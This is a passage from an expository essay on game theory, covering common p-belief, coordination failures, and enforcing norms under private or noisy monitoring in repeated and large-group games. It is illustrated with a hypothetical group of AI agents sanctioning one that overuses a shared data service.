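The public alarm works because the two agents' information agrees, but the agreement need not be complete. Suppose the 80% detectors give both agents the same reading in some rounds, perhaps because they draw on the same log, and err independently in the rest. If the readings are shared in 15% of rounds, the chance that one agent is alarmed when the other is rises from 0.53 to 0.6. Agents built on the same model might share many mistakes, which would make it easier for them to act together, including to punish the innocent.

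Very accurate information can be useless if it is private. In an example that Kajii and Morris analyse, two people each see a point on a circle, and the two points are never more than ε apart. If ε is zero, every event is common p-belief whenever it happens, but if ε is positive and small enough, an event that excludes some stretch of the circle is never common p-belief for any p above one half.

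The same thing can happen with request counts. Suppose agents 2 and 5 each measure agent 7's requests per minute, and each considers the other's reading equally likely to be anywhere within 5 requests of its own. Say agent 5 withdraws its key at any reading above 100. At a reading of 100, agent 2 sees only a 0.5 probability that agent 5 will withdraw, and this probability reaches the threshold of 0.6 only at 101. But if agent 2 waits for 101, agent 5 has to wait for 102, and so on. The same reasoning eventually rules out withdrawing at a reading of 300, even though neither agent would then doubt the overuse. It would stop at any reading high enough for an agent to withdraw alone. The two agents would do better with a published count, even one that was wrong by 50 requests, than with these measurements.

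Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, points out that more information can make coordination harder. If two people know only that an event is 99% likely, it is common 0.99-belief. If each of them also gets private information like the players' in the electronic mail game, the event is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more.

### When belief at every level is not enough

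Agents 2 and 5 might try to check their beliefs level by level. Agent 2 would ask whether it believes with probability at least p that the violation occurred, whether it believes with probability at least p that agent 5 does, whether it believes with probability at least p that agent 5 believes that agent 2 does, and so on. Morris calls belief at all these levels iterated p-belief and shows that it can hold even when common p-belief fails.

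In his example there are six equally likely situations, here called A to F. With agents 2 and 5 as the two individuals, they are as follows:

- Agent 7 broke the limit in A, B and C and kept to it in D, E and F.
- Agent 2 recognizes C and D when they occur, but cannot tell A from B, or E from F.
- Agent 5 learns only whether the situation is one of A, C and D or one of B, E and F.

Suppose the situation is C. Agent 2 is certain that the violation happened. Agent 5 thinks the probability is 2/3, because it happened in A and C but not in D. Agent 5 also thinks there is a 2/3 probability that agent 2 believes the violation happened. Agent 2 knows all this. Agent 5 assigns the same probability to agent 2 believing that agent 5 believes it happened, because agent 2 believes this in C and D. However long the chain of beliefs about beliefs grows, the probability never falls below 2/3.

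Yet with a threshold of 0.6, the two agents cannot sanction together if agent 2 acts only when it is sure of a violation. That condition keeps agent 2 out in D. In A, agent 2 thinks the state is equally likely to be B, where agent 5 would stay out, so agent 2 stays out too. Agent 2 would therefore withdraw its key only in C. Agent 5 gives C a probability of only 1/3, so it stays out, and agent 2 then does the same. Agent 5 finds the violation likely, and finds it likely that agent 2 expects agent 5 to believe in it. But common p-belief requires agent 5 to find it likely that both are true at once, and agent 5 does not.

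Morris proves that an event can be iterated 0.999-belief almost all the time and still never be common 0.501-belief. His example has about 5 × 10<sup>13,213</sup> possible situations, though he proves only that at least nine are necessary. For any fixed number of situations, however, iterated belief with a high enough probability implies common p-belief.

There is no such gap when the threshold is below one half, which is the case whenever b is greater than c. For these cases, Morris and Shin report that if people share the same prior probabilities and a fact is true with probability 1 − δ, it is common p-belief with probability at least 1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p), whatever information each person has. With p = 1/3, a fact that is 99% likely is common p-belief at least 98% of the time. This result is more useful for the norm than for the violation, because the agents can usually be confident that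 the norm is in force, while violations are rare.

Penalizing any agent that leaves another to sanction alone can bring the threshold below one half. Morris and Shin use this change to let their generals coordinate. If the bystander also lost 3, b would rise from 2 to 5 and the threshold would fall to 3/8. The 80% private detectors would then be good enough. But somebody would have to see who stood by and impose the penalty.

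### Sanctions of varying severity

Common p-belief is not always enough when agents must agree on how much to punish as well as whether to punish. Morris and Shin describe two people who want to meet somewhere along a street, preferably at one end in dry weather and at the other end in wet weather. One person sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is wrong with a small probability ε. The true weather is common (1 − ε)-belief, but in equilibrium they must ignore the weather and always meet at the same spot.

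The same problem arises if agents 2 and 5 want to boycott agent 7 for equally long, and longer for a severe violation than for a mild one. Agent 2 sees how severe the violation was, while agent 5 has a reading that is wrong 5% of the time. Suppose agent 5 plans to refuse for 10 hours after a severe reading and 2 hours after a mild one. Agent 2's best reply is to hedge, refusing for 9.6 hours after a severe violation and 2.4 hours after a mild one. Agent 5's best reply is then 9.24 and 2.76 hours. Each reply shrinks the difference between the two lengths by a tenth, and neither agent wants to change its plan only when both use one fixed length for every violation. This happens because the agents can choose any length. If the norm allowed only 2 hours or 10, neither could hedge, and they could match the sanction to the violation. Agents with private information therefore have a reason to agree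 on a short list of penalties in advance.

### What people do

Psychologists have tested whether people distinguish between these states of knowledge. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas and colleagues (2014) asked participants to choose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working with a partner for a higher profit, which they would receive only if the partner also chose to work together. The four experiments included 1,033 people in total, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

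The participants played butchers and bakers. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small profit, or hot dog buns for a larger one if the butcher made hot dogs, which paid only on days when the price was high. The experimenters varied what each player knew about the price:

- **Private knowledge:** a messenger told the player the price, and the player did not know whether the partner had heard it.
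- **Shared knowledge:** the player also knew that the partner knew the price. In a further version, the player knew as well that the partner knew that the player knew.
- **Common knowledge:** a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas said that about 15% of people tried to work together when they had private knowledge, about 50% with shared knowledge and about 85% with common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, which covers a talk by the co-author Steven Pinker, gives about 10%, just under half and about 90% for the same three conditions.

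The low figure for private knowledge does not support premise 4, because a player who has no idea whether the partner has heard the price has good reason to expect joint work to fail whether or not the premise is true. The difference between the figures for shared and common knowledge is better evidence, since in both cases each player knows that the other knows the price. But half of the players took the risk without common knowledge, so it is not strictly necessary.

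The results do not fit the threshold formula neatly either. If people compared a probability with c/(b + c), more of them should have taken the risk when the payoffs were better. But Thomas said that the share of people who took the risk with private knowledge stayed at about 15% even when the experimenters varied the payoffs and the number of people. People may sort situations into a few types instead of estimating probabilities.

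These players were seeking a profit and had nobody to punish. A sanction with a quorum is more like a game in which a group gets a benefit only if enough members contribute. *Common knowledge promotes cooperation in the threshold public goods game* (Deutchman, Amir and colleagues, 2022) reports three studies of such a game with 5,580 people. Participants were more likely to contribute when the required minimum was common knowledge than when they knew it privately. Common knowledge had this effect by changing how many others they predicted would contribute and how certain they were of those predictions, as one would expect from premise 3. The common knowledge concerned the rules for joint action, which a group can settle before anyone breaks a norm.

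People seem to recognize common knowledge mainly by whether an event was public. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026), participants read stories in which two characters learned of an event such as a car crash. When the characters had witnessed it in each other's presence, 63% of participants thought it was justified to say that they held beliefs about each other's beliefs to any depth. But 23% thought so even when one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge. An agent that made this mistake about a private observation would start a joint sanction that no other agent joined.

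Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, devised a game that penalizes that mistake. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only her own arrival time. They would like to meet in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office. If one goes to the canteen and the other to the office, both receive a heavy penalty. Someone who arrives at 8:50 knows that her colleague may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that her colleague may arrive at 8:50 and so think that she herself may arrive at 9:00. The same reasoning extends back to the earliest possible arrival. As with the request counts, however early they arrive, they never have common knowledge that both arrived before 9:00. They can rule out the penalty only if both always go to the office.

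Hardly any of the 802 participants drew that conclusion. About 90% of those who arrived at 8:40 went to the canteen, as did about half of those who arrived at 8:50, and nearly half of the pairs with someone arriving at 8:50 failed to coordinate. The 680 participants recruited online began with a bonus of $10 and could have kept $9.80 by always going to the office, but they kept $2.36 on average. Repeated penalties barely changed what people did. Afterwards, fewer than 4% of all participants said there was no safe time to go to the canteen, and 89% said that after an arrival at 8:10 it was common knowledge that both had come before 9:00.

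Bolander and colleagues conclude that people treat a few levels of shared knowledge as if they were common knowledge. But most of the participants' choices made sense given what everyone else was doing. Someone who arrives at 8:20 and expects her colleague to go to the canteen does best to go too, and when both arrived before 8:50, they met there more than 80% of the time. The losses came from cases near the cut-off, where neither player could tell whether the other had arrived before or after it.

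## Punishing on private evidence in repeated games

Withdrawing a key works only if another agent withdraws one as well, and an agent that acts alone ends up worse off. Many sanctions don't need a second agent and don't hurt an agent that acts alone. Suppose agents 2 and 7 send each other one stored answer every round. Checking that the answer is still correct before sending it lowers the sender's payoff by 1 unit and raises the receiver's by 3. If agent 7 stops checking, agent 2 can stop too. Agent 2 needs no partner to do this, and it gains 1 unit a round, at least until agent 7 responds. Premises 1 and 2 of the sceptical argument, that a sanction takes several agents and that a lone sanctioner loses by it, are therefore both false here.

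Game theorists call this a donation game. The benefit b is 3 and the cost c is 1, as in the partnership in the first section, so each agent earns 2 units a round if both check. If each agent can see what the other did, the threat to stop checking forever keeps patient agents honest. But suppose each agent can only test the answers it receives, and the test gives the wrong result 10% of the time.

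### A wrong signal that everyone sees

Agents can punish on unreliable evidence if they all see the same evidence. Green and Porter (1984) modelled a cartel whose members agree to limit their output. The firms cannot see how much the others produce, but they all see the market price, which can fall because someone has cheated or because demand is weak. They therefore agree on a trigger price. If the price drops below it, they start a price war, in which they all produce more for a fixed number of rounds before returning to their limits. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so the firms know that every price war punishes firms that have done nothing wrong. Each firm still joins in because it has seen the same price as the others and expects them to raise their output, so it would gain nothing by holding back. The price wars are necessary because cheating would be profitable without them.

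Punishing the innocent can greatly reduce the payoff from cooperation. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, give an example with the partnership payoffs, in which a shared price is high with probability 0.9 if both partners cooperate, 0.8 if one defects and 0.1 if both do. Defecting gains a partner 1 unit and raises the probability of a low price by only 0.1, so to deter defection, a low price has to reduce each partner's future payoff by 10 units. Since the price is low in 10% of rounds even when both cooperate, the punishments reduce each partner's average payoff from 2 units a round to 1. Greater patience does not reduce this loss. Partners who sometimes defect at random can do slightly better, at about 1.04 units a round, because the price reveals much more about whether one partner cooperated when the other defects.

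The loss is so large because the price does not show who cheated, so both partners have to suffer. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) showed that patient players can avoid nearly all of this loss if the public signal distinguishes between culprits, because the group can then shift payoff from the likely offender to the others without wasting any. Under this condition they proved a folk theorem, meaning that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome in equilibrium. For the ten agents, a status page that named the likely overuser would be far more useful than one that showed only the total load.

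*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) applies the theorem to firms that have agreed to tell one another about security breaches, although each would rather conceal its own. A public rating of the firms' honesty can sustain disclosure among patient firms even if the rating is sometimes wrong. Without a public rating, the firms in the model have to tell one another what they privately suspect.

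### Why the same threat unravels in private

Agents 2 and 7 each see only their own test results. Suppose each plans to check its answers until it gets a bad test result, and then never to check again. In the first round, agent 2 gets a bad result.

Agent 2 expects agent 7 to have followed the plan, so it concludes that the test was wrong. It also expects that agent 7's own test came out good, with probability 0.9, and that agent 7 is about to check its next answer. If agent 2 carries out the threat, it gains a little at first, but agent 7 will probably notice and stop checking too. With δ = 0.9, agent 2's total payoff from then on is about 3.0 if it carries out the threat and about 7.1 if it carries on as if the test had come out good. Agent 2 therefore ignores the bad result. Agent 7 can work this out in advance, so it has no reason to check its first answer.

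The argument extends to any plan without randomization, as long as the two agents' errors are independent. Agent 2 then learns nothing from its test results about what agent 7 has seen, and so nothing about whether agent 7 is about to reward or punish it. *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) reports Matsushima's (1991) proof that constant defection is the only equilibrium of this kind in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if players ignore information irrelevant to their payoffs.

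This is a better argument for the sceptic than premises 1 and 2. Agent 2 can punish alone and lose little by it, but it has no reason to think there is anything to punish. The members of Green and Porter's cartel are just as sure that nobody has cheated, but they punish anyway because they all see the same price.

### Starting from doubt

Sekiguchi (1997) found a remedy that makes players less sure of one another. At the start, each player randomly chooses whether to follow the trigger plan or never cooperate. A bad test result is then informative, because agent 7 may be one of the agents that never check.

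Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, point out, however, that after enough good results agent 2 becomes so confident in agent 7 that it again attributes a single bad result to error. With the numbers above, the two plans have equal expected payoffs only if each agent follows the trigger plan with probability 0.19. Stopping is worthwhile only if agent 2 puts the chance that agent 7 is still checking below 0.19, but after two good results and then a bad one, it still puts that chance at 0.33.

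Players can get around this by splitting their relationship into several interleaved games. Agents 2 and 7 could split theirs into four, with rounds 1, 5, 9 and so on as one game, rounds 2, 6, 10 and so on as another, and the remaining rounds divided the same way. Within each game the next round is four rounds away, so the agents discount it by 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 0.66, and have less to lose by ending their cooperation. One bad result is then always enough to make stopping worthwhile. However, each agent now follows the trigger plan with probability only 0.45 and expects about a quarter of what full cooperation would give it. The method does much better when errors are rare.

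No agent has to randomize for this to work. As Aoyagi and colleagues note, a random choice by one opponent is equivalent to a population of opponents who follow different fixed plans. An agent that deals with strangers' software may well face such a population.

### Readings that nearly agree

If the agents' errors tend to coincide, an agent with a bad reading can also infer what the others have probably seen. Mailath and Morris study monitoring that is almost public, where each agent has its own reading of a signal and is nearly certain that all the others have the same reading. Suppose each of the ten agents downloads its own copy of a status page. The page shows an alarm in 20% of rounds, and 1% of the copies show the opposite of the page. An agent that sees an alarm is about 95% sure that any particular other agent sees one too.

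Mailath and Morris prove that a strict equilibrium under public monitoring remains an equilibrium when players' readings disagree, if the disagreement is small enough and behaviour depends only on the last L readings, for some fixed L. The rule "refuse to deal for two rounds after an alarm" depends only on recent readings in this way.

An agent may not want to keep following a rule that makes it refuse to cooperate forever after one alarm. Suppose it starts refusing after an alarm and then sees no more alarms for fifty rounds. Alarms would be common if everybody were refusing, so it will conclude that its first reading was wrong and that the others are still cooperating, and it will want to rejoin them. Mailath and Morris show that when agents' private readings are sufficiently varied, rules that let an early signal affect behaviour indefinitely typically fail, however slightly the agents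 disagree. For agents with nearly identical information, a fixed-length suspension is therefore safer than permanent expulsion.

Players with short memories can still cooperate. *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring* (Mailath and Olszewski, 2008) proves that the folk theorem for perfect monitoring still holds when players can use only rules with limited memory. But Mailath and Morris cite work by Cole and Kocherlakota (2005) showing that when public signals are noisy, symmetric rules with limited memory support far less cooperation than rules without a limit in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

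### Belief-free equilibria

In the equilibria above, each agent has to estimate what the others have seen. Piccione (2002) found strategies for the prisoner's dilemma that make the estimate unnecessary, and Ely and Välimäki (1999) developed a simple version in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

Let each agent check its next answer with probability g after a good test result and with a lower probability h after a bad one. The tests err with probability ε. Agent 2 can then work out what a check is worth to it:

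1. Checking costs agent 2 an amount c now.
2. It raises the chance that agent 7's test comes out good from ε to 1 − ε, an increase of 1 − 2ε.
3. A good result makes agent 7 more likely to check its own next answer, by g − h.
4. That check would be worth b to agent 2, but only in the next round, so agent 2 values it at δb.

Agent 7 reacts only to its latest test result, so agent 2 gains nothing further. The cost and the benefit of checking are equal when

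δ(1 − 2ε)(g − h)b = c.

If this condition holds, agent 2 does equally well whether or not it checks, in every round and after any test results. It is therefore willing to check with probabilities g and h itself, and when it does, agent 7 is indifferent too.

With b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the condition requires g − h to be 1/2.16, or about 0.46. If the agents always check after a good result, so that g = 1, they must check about 54% of the time after a bad one. The share of rounds x in which each agent checks then settles at about 93%, the solution to x = 0.54 + 0.46(0.1 + 0.8x). If both agents begin by checking, each earns the equivalent of 1.875 units a round, or 94% of what full cooperation would give. If both test results instead appeared on a shared page and the agents used a harsher sanction, where they stopped checking forever after the first bad result, each would earn only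 37% of the full amount, by a formula that Aoyagi and colleagues give.

No agent needs to know what another saw. Agent 7 never learns whether agent 2's test came out bad, and agent 2 never learns whether agent 7 really skipped a check. The violation is therefore not even mutual knowledge, let alone common knowledge, but the threat of punishment still works as a deterrent. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) defines an equilibrium as belief-free if each player's strategy remains optimal whatever the player believes about the others' private histories. Even if someone leaked all of agent 7's test results to agent 2, agent 2 would have no reason to change its behaviour. The agents do need to share the rule itself, which specifies the norm and the sanction, including the values of g and h.

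The difference between g and h can't exceed 1, so the method can meet this condition only if b, δ and the accuracy of the tests are large enough to make δ(1 − 2ε)b at least c. In the example, the method works with tests that are wrong up to about 31% of the time. Ely and Välimäki prove that patient players with sufficiently accurate private signals can reach any feasible payoffs that leave each player at least as well off as it could ensure alone, even if their errors are independent.

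The prisoner's dilemma is unusually favourable to this approach. Ely and colleagues show that belief-free strategies are too limited to give a folk theorem in most other games, even as errors vanish. Sugaya's *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2011) uses more elaborate strategies to prove one for almost all games with any number of players, provided that each player can receive enough different signals. The players need neither messages nor a shared source of randomness, but they must be patient enough for the group in question. Sugaya and Wolitzky, in *Repeated games with many players*, find that cooperation becomes impossible if signals carry too little information per player.

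Premise 4, that assurance requires common knowledge of the violation, therefore fails in repeated games too. However, Sugaya's theorem shows only that suitable strategies exist, not that agents would find them.

### The objection from indifference

In the belief-free equilibrium, agent 2 is indifferent between punishing a bad result and ignoring it, so any change that breaks this indifference removes the sanction. If δ were 0.91 instead of 0.9, checking would give agent 2 a slightly higher payoff than not checking, and it should check whatever its tests showed. If δ were 0.89, it should never check.

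Cavounidis and colleagues study strategies that remain in equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor, so that players need not know the exact value. Under perfect monitoring, a folk theorem still holds with a small adjustment. But they prove that in the prisoner's dilemma with independent private errors, the only outcome that survives is defection in every round. Any other outcome would require players to be indifferent between actions, and that indifference holds only at a specific discount factor.

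Heller makes a different objection, about what happens in a population. Suppose nearly all agents follow the rule with g = 1 and h = 0.54, and a few never check. Against a rule-follower, both kinds earn 1.875 units a round. Against an agent that never checks, a rule-follower still checks about 58% of the time, because it sometimes misreads bad answers as good and often forgives those it detects. It therefore loses about 0.58 units a round, while two agents that never check earn 0 with each other. The agents that never check do at least as well against everyone, and they gradually take over. Heller proves that in the prisoner's dilemma, every belief-free equilibrium with any cooperation can be invaded in this way.

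Ely and Välimäki's strategies, which look back only one round, are also sensitive to small random changes in payoffs. *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2008) lets each player's payoffs vary slightly in each round, and only that player sees the change. Under perfect monitoring, the strategies then almost never approximate an equilibrium in which players still look back only one round. If players can remember the whole game, the strategies do approximate an equilibrium, and the private payoff changes can take the place of deliberate randomization.

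Another reply is that the results of Cavounidis and colleagues and of Matsushima assume exactly independent errors, which Cavounidis and colleagues acknowledge is a special case. When errors are sufficiently correlated, as with the copies of the status page, cooperation can rest on strict incentives, and Heller agrees that some of these equilibria are stable. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2023) shows that strict incentives are also possible if the players can talk. Heller also reports that Sugaya and Takahashi (2013) found belief-free equilibria to be generally the only ones that survive small changes in how players observe one another. Heller concludes from the two results together that only defection withstands changes both in monitoring and in opponents' behaviour.

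For programs, the objection about δ is weaker than the one about populations. If a contract ended the exchange after each round with a fixed, published probability, every agent could know δ exactly. An owner whose agent was programmed to check 54% of the time after a bad result would lose nothing by leaving the program alone. But if owners regularly copied whichever program had earned the most, they would reproduce the invasion Heller describes. Belief-free cooperation therefore looks feasible if agents' rules stay fixed, but fragile if the rules change in response to profit.

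### Contagion

The agents so far have dealt with the same partner every round, so a victim could punish the offender directly. Kandori (1992) and Ellison (1994) studied games in which players meet a new, anonymous partner each time and see only what that partner does to them. They proposed a contagion strategy, in which each player cooperates until they meet a defection and then defects against everyone. Victims punish their next partners, who punish theirs, and the punishment eventually reaches the offender. In effect, the whole group sanctions the offender, although no agent has to announce the violation or identify who committed it.

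Suppose the ten agents pair up at random every round and can judge answers perfectly, and agent 7 stops checking. If everyone follows the contagion strategy, the breakdown reaches all ten agents in fewer than five rounds on average. Agent 7's total payoff at δ = 0.9 falls from 20 to about 8, so it has a strong reason to keep checking. The other nine agents also lose the benefits of future cooperation, though they did nothing wrong.

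Errors make contagion much more damaging. If each test is wrong 10% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten agents sees a false breach in the first round. Even with an error rate of 1%, the first false breach appears after about ten rounds on average, and cooperation then collapses although nobody has broken the norm.

Victims may also not pass the punishment on. An agent that has just met its first defection may prefer to keep cooperating for a while to slow the collapse of cooperation. Kandori's equilibrium therefore works only if an agent loses enough by cooperating with a defector. Ellison removed this restriction by adjusting how severe the punishment is, for instance by having everyone return to cooperation at times set by a public random signal. That signal would also limit the damage from errors, but it reintroduces something that all the agents observe together.

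People do not seem to sustain cooperation through contagion strategies except in very small groups. Aoyagi and colleagues describe an experiment by Duffy and Ochs (2009) in which participants who changed partners within groups of 6 or 14 did not sustain cooperation, even where a contagion strategy could have supported it in theory. Later experiments by Camera and Casari also found that cooperation was fragile when partners changed.

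### An experiment with all three kinds of monitoring

People do much better with a fixed partner, even when their evidence is private. Aoyagi and colleagues had 206 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each game had a 0.1 probability of ending after every round (δ = 0.9), and when it ended, participants started a new game with a new partner. Under perfect monitoring, each player saw what the other had done. In the two noisy treatments, a signal of each player's action was wrong 10% of the time. Under public monitoring both players saw both signals, and under private monitoring each saw only the signal about the other. Expected payoffs were the same in all three treatments, and the benefit of cooperation was 3.8 times its cost.

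The first three rows below describe the last four games of each session, when participants had gained experience. The fifth and sixth rows concern the difference between cooperation rates after a good signal and after a bad one, which is g − h in the belief-free condition.

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
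| Both players choose the same action | 72% | 71% | 66% |
| Cooperation by a player who cooperated and then saw a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| g − h, observed | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| g − h, predicted by the belief-free condition | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Over all rounds, participants cooperated as often under private monitoring as under perfect monitoring, and the difference from public monitoring was not statistically significant. Kindness alone does not explain their cooperation, because the first-round rate was 26 percentage points higher than Aoyagi and colleagues had predicted from earlier experiments for a one-round game with the same payoffs.

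However, the participants did not follow the simple belief-free strategy. Noise weakens the threat of punishment, so the belief-free condition requires players to react more strongly to signals when the signals are less reliable, but the participants reacted less strongly. *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama, 2016) reports a similar mismatch. Many of its participants played generous tit-for-tat, a randomized rule that forgives some bad signals, but did not retaliate at the rates that equilibrium requires.

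Aoyagi and colleagues also estimated which strategies their participants used. Under private monitoring, the most common was to always defect (27%), followed by a rule that keeps a running tally of good and bad signals and defects only while the tally is negative (20%), and a rule that defects forever after three bad signals in a row (10%). The two cooperative rules usually tolerate a single bad signal, as agent 2 did when it attributed one to error, but punish repeated ones. In the final version of the study, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) also conclude that strategies are more lenient and more complex under noisy monitoring, and that this limits the harm from noise.

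The participants had advantages that AI agents may lack. At the end of each game, they saw everything both players had done and every signal either had received, so they could learn how often bad signals were mistaken. They also faced only one partner at a time and could punish by withholding their own cooperation, so their success is weak evidence about sanctions that need a quorum.

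## Limits set by group size, noise and agents who never comply

Each participant in that experiment had only one partner to watch. In a large group there is more behaviour to watch, and each agent has less effect on what the others see. The folk theorems in the previous section don't establish whether enforcement is still possible under these conditions, because they apply to a fixed group whose members are as patient as necessary. Ten agents with δ = 0.9 may be able to enforce a norm that 100,000 agents with the same δ cannot.

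### How much a group learns in a round

In a version of the donation game with N agents, an agent that keeps to its limit gives up 1 unit a round, and the other agents gain 3 units in total. All agents hear the same alarm, which sounds whenever at least one of them has broken the limit. They threaten to stop complying forever once it sounds.

A violation always sets off this alarm, so the threat works in a group of any size at any δ above 1/3, the same threshold as for two partners. Sugaya and Wolitzky use a similar alarm in *Repeated Games with Many Players* to show that one bit of information per round can be enough, however large the group.

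They then add noise, so that agents sometimes slip and do the opposite of what they intended. If each agent independently slips 10% of the time, a deliberate violation changes whether the alarm sounds only when no other agent has slipped. The chance of that is 39% with ten agents and less than 1 in 10<sup>45</sup> with 1,000. With 1,000 agents, the alarm sounds in practically every round, so nobody has a reason to comply.

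A better one-bit alarm might sound only when unusually many agents have broken the limit, but Sugaya and Wolitzky's main result covers every such design. They measure the information in each round's signal by its channel capacity, C, which is the most that the signal can reduce uncertainty, on average, about what all the agents did, however they behave. An alarm that either sounds or stays silent has a capacity of at most one bit. When agents slip independently, the amounts that the signal reveals about each of them add up to at most C. In a group of N, the signal therefore reveals at most C/N about the average agent, and a threat based on it can't deter much if C/N is small.

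In any equilibrium, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove, the average agent's gain from deviating in a single round is at most

√(δ/(1 − δ) × C/N) × κ × ū.

Here ū is the difference between an agent's best and worst payoffs in a round, and κ = √2(1 − 2π)/π, where π is the probability of a slip. C is in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Cooperation is therefore impossible when (1 − δ)N/C is large. With 10% slips, δ = 0.9 and the payoffs above, no one-bit signal can sustain full compliance among more than about 13,000 agents. Rarer slips increase κ, which raises this limit.

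The model has public monitoring, but the bound also holds under private monitoring, even if a mediator collects all the signals and privately tells each agent what to do. The group as a whole learns too little, so pooling what its members know would not solve the problem.

The bound concerns the average agent, so it doesn't cover a group in which only one seller is tempted to cheat thousands of buyers and only that seller needs to be watched. It also depends on agents slipping independently. If they all slip together, perhaps because they run on the same model, the bound no longer tightens as the group grows.

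Groups can avoid this limit if C grows with N. Ratings of individual sellers, as on eBay, carry more information as the number of sellers grows, while a market price or the total load on the data service carries a roughly fixed amount however many agents contribute to it. Random auditing also provides more information as the group grows, at lower cost than ratings. In each round, every agent faces the same small chance that an audit will publicly reveal what it did. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a folk theorem for random auditing when (1 − δ)N log N/C is small, so their impossibility result is tight up to a factor of log N.

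The extra log N factor comes from the proof. Each agent accumulates rewards and penalties over a block of rounds, based only on signals about its own conduct. If one agent has an extreme run of luck, its total reaches its limit and the whole group has to change its behaviour for the rest of the block. This is more likely in a larger group, but log N grows slowly, from 2.3 for ten agents to 11.5 for 100,000.

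### Punishing the group or the offender

Audits also let the group punish offenders individually. Under collective punishment, as in Green and Porter's price wars, everyone's future payoffs fall together. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that collective punishment cannot sustain cooperation in a large group unless 1/(1 − δ) is exponentially large relative to N. This holds even if the group perfectly observes what every agent did.

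The best collective scheme punishes everyone when the number of breaches in a round reaches some threshold. If the threshold is close to the number of accidental breaches the group expects, the group often punishes itself for accidents. If the threshold is much higher, one more violation almost never triggers the punishment.

The table below applies these results to the game above, with a 10% slip rate. It gives only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the payoffs are invented and the minimum in the first row may be far below what a group needs.

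| | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information below which full compliance is impossible at δ = 0.9, in bits per round | 0.0008 | 0.08 | 8 |
| Audits per round that are enough at δ = 0.9, if the group excludes offenders | 0.7 | 70 | 7,000 |
| Value of 1/(1 − δ) that agents need if everyone stops complying after too many breaches | 4 | 2 billion | more than 10<sup>600</sup> |

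The first row comes from the formula. In the second row, each agent has a 7% chance of being audited each round. If the audit reveals a breach, the others permanently stop dealing with that agent, and a newcomer replaces it. An agent that tries to violate the norm gains 0.8 units on average, allowing for the times it complies by mistake, and raises its chance of exclusion by 5.6 percentage points. Exclusion reduces its future payoffs by about 15 units, so it prefers to comply. The audits also catch accidental violations, which reduces a compliant agent's payoff by about 6%. None of these figures depends on group size.

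In the third row, the agents comply until breaches in one round reach the best threshold for their group size, then stop complying permanently. The threshold is 2 for ten agents and 157 for 1,000. At δ = 0.9, 1/(1 − δ) is 10, so collective punishment works for the ten agents but not for the larger groups.

Large human groups seem to rely on targeted sanctions too. Sugaya and Wolitzky's example is the federation of maple syrup producers in Quebec, which has more than 7,000 members and accounts for over 90% of Canadian production. The federation monitors each member's sales and can search a violator's premises, impound syrup, impose fines and eventually seize the farm. Sugaya and Wolitzky see no sign that individual producers comply because they fear a price war.

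### Signals that protect privacy

The owners of the data service might not want to reveal what individual agents did. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2018) shows that withholding this information weakens enforcement. The paper uses differential privacy, a standard from computer science for releasing data without revealing much about any one person. A signal is (ε, γ)-differentially private if a change in one agent's action can raise the probability of any observation from P to at most e<sup>ε</sup>P + γ.

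If payoffs in a round range from 0 to 1, they prove, no agent in equilibrium can have more to gain by deviating in that round than

δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ).

A deviation changes what the other agents see by at most about ε + γ, and all future payoffs together are worth at most δ/(1 − δ). The result holds for both public and private signals, as long as agents learn nothing further from their own payoffs.

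Publishing the actions of k agents drawn at random from n is differentially private with ε = 0 and γ = k/n. In the game above, a violator gains a quarter of the payoff range. At δ = 0.9, the service would therefore have to reveal the actions of at least 2.8% of agents each round to deter violations. The 7% audit rate in the table is two and a half times this minimum.

If the service instead published the share of agents that broke the limit, with a fixed amount of noise added, the deterrent would shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n. Agents in a large group would then behave almost as if they would never meet again. Pai and colleagues use privacy only to measure how much one agent influences a signal, but the trade-off also matters in practice, because a report that hides what each agent did also hides who broke the norm.

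### Agents that never comply

So far, every agent has responded to incentives. A group of AI agents may include a few that do not, because of a bug or an indifferent owner. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, show that such agents can destroy cooperation in a large anonymous group, even if they are rare and everyone else is extremely patient. They make two assumptions about the group:

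- **A pairwise dominant action:** an agent that violates the norm always earns more in that round than one that complies.
- **A smooth distribution:** no particular number of non-compliers is much more likely than the next number up or down. This holds in a large group if, for example, each agent is a non-complier with an independent probability of 1%.

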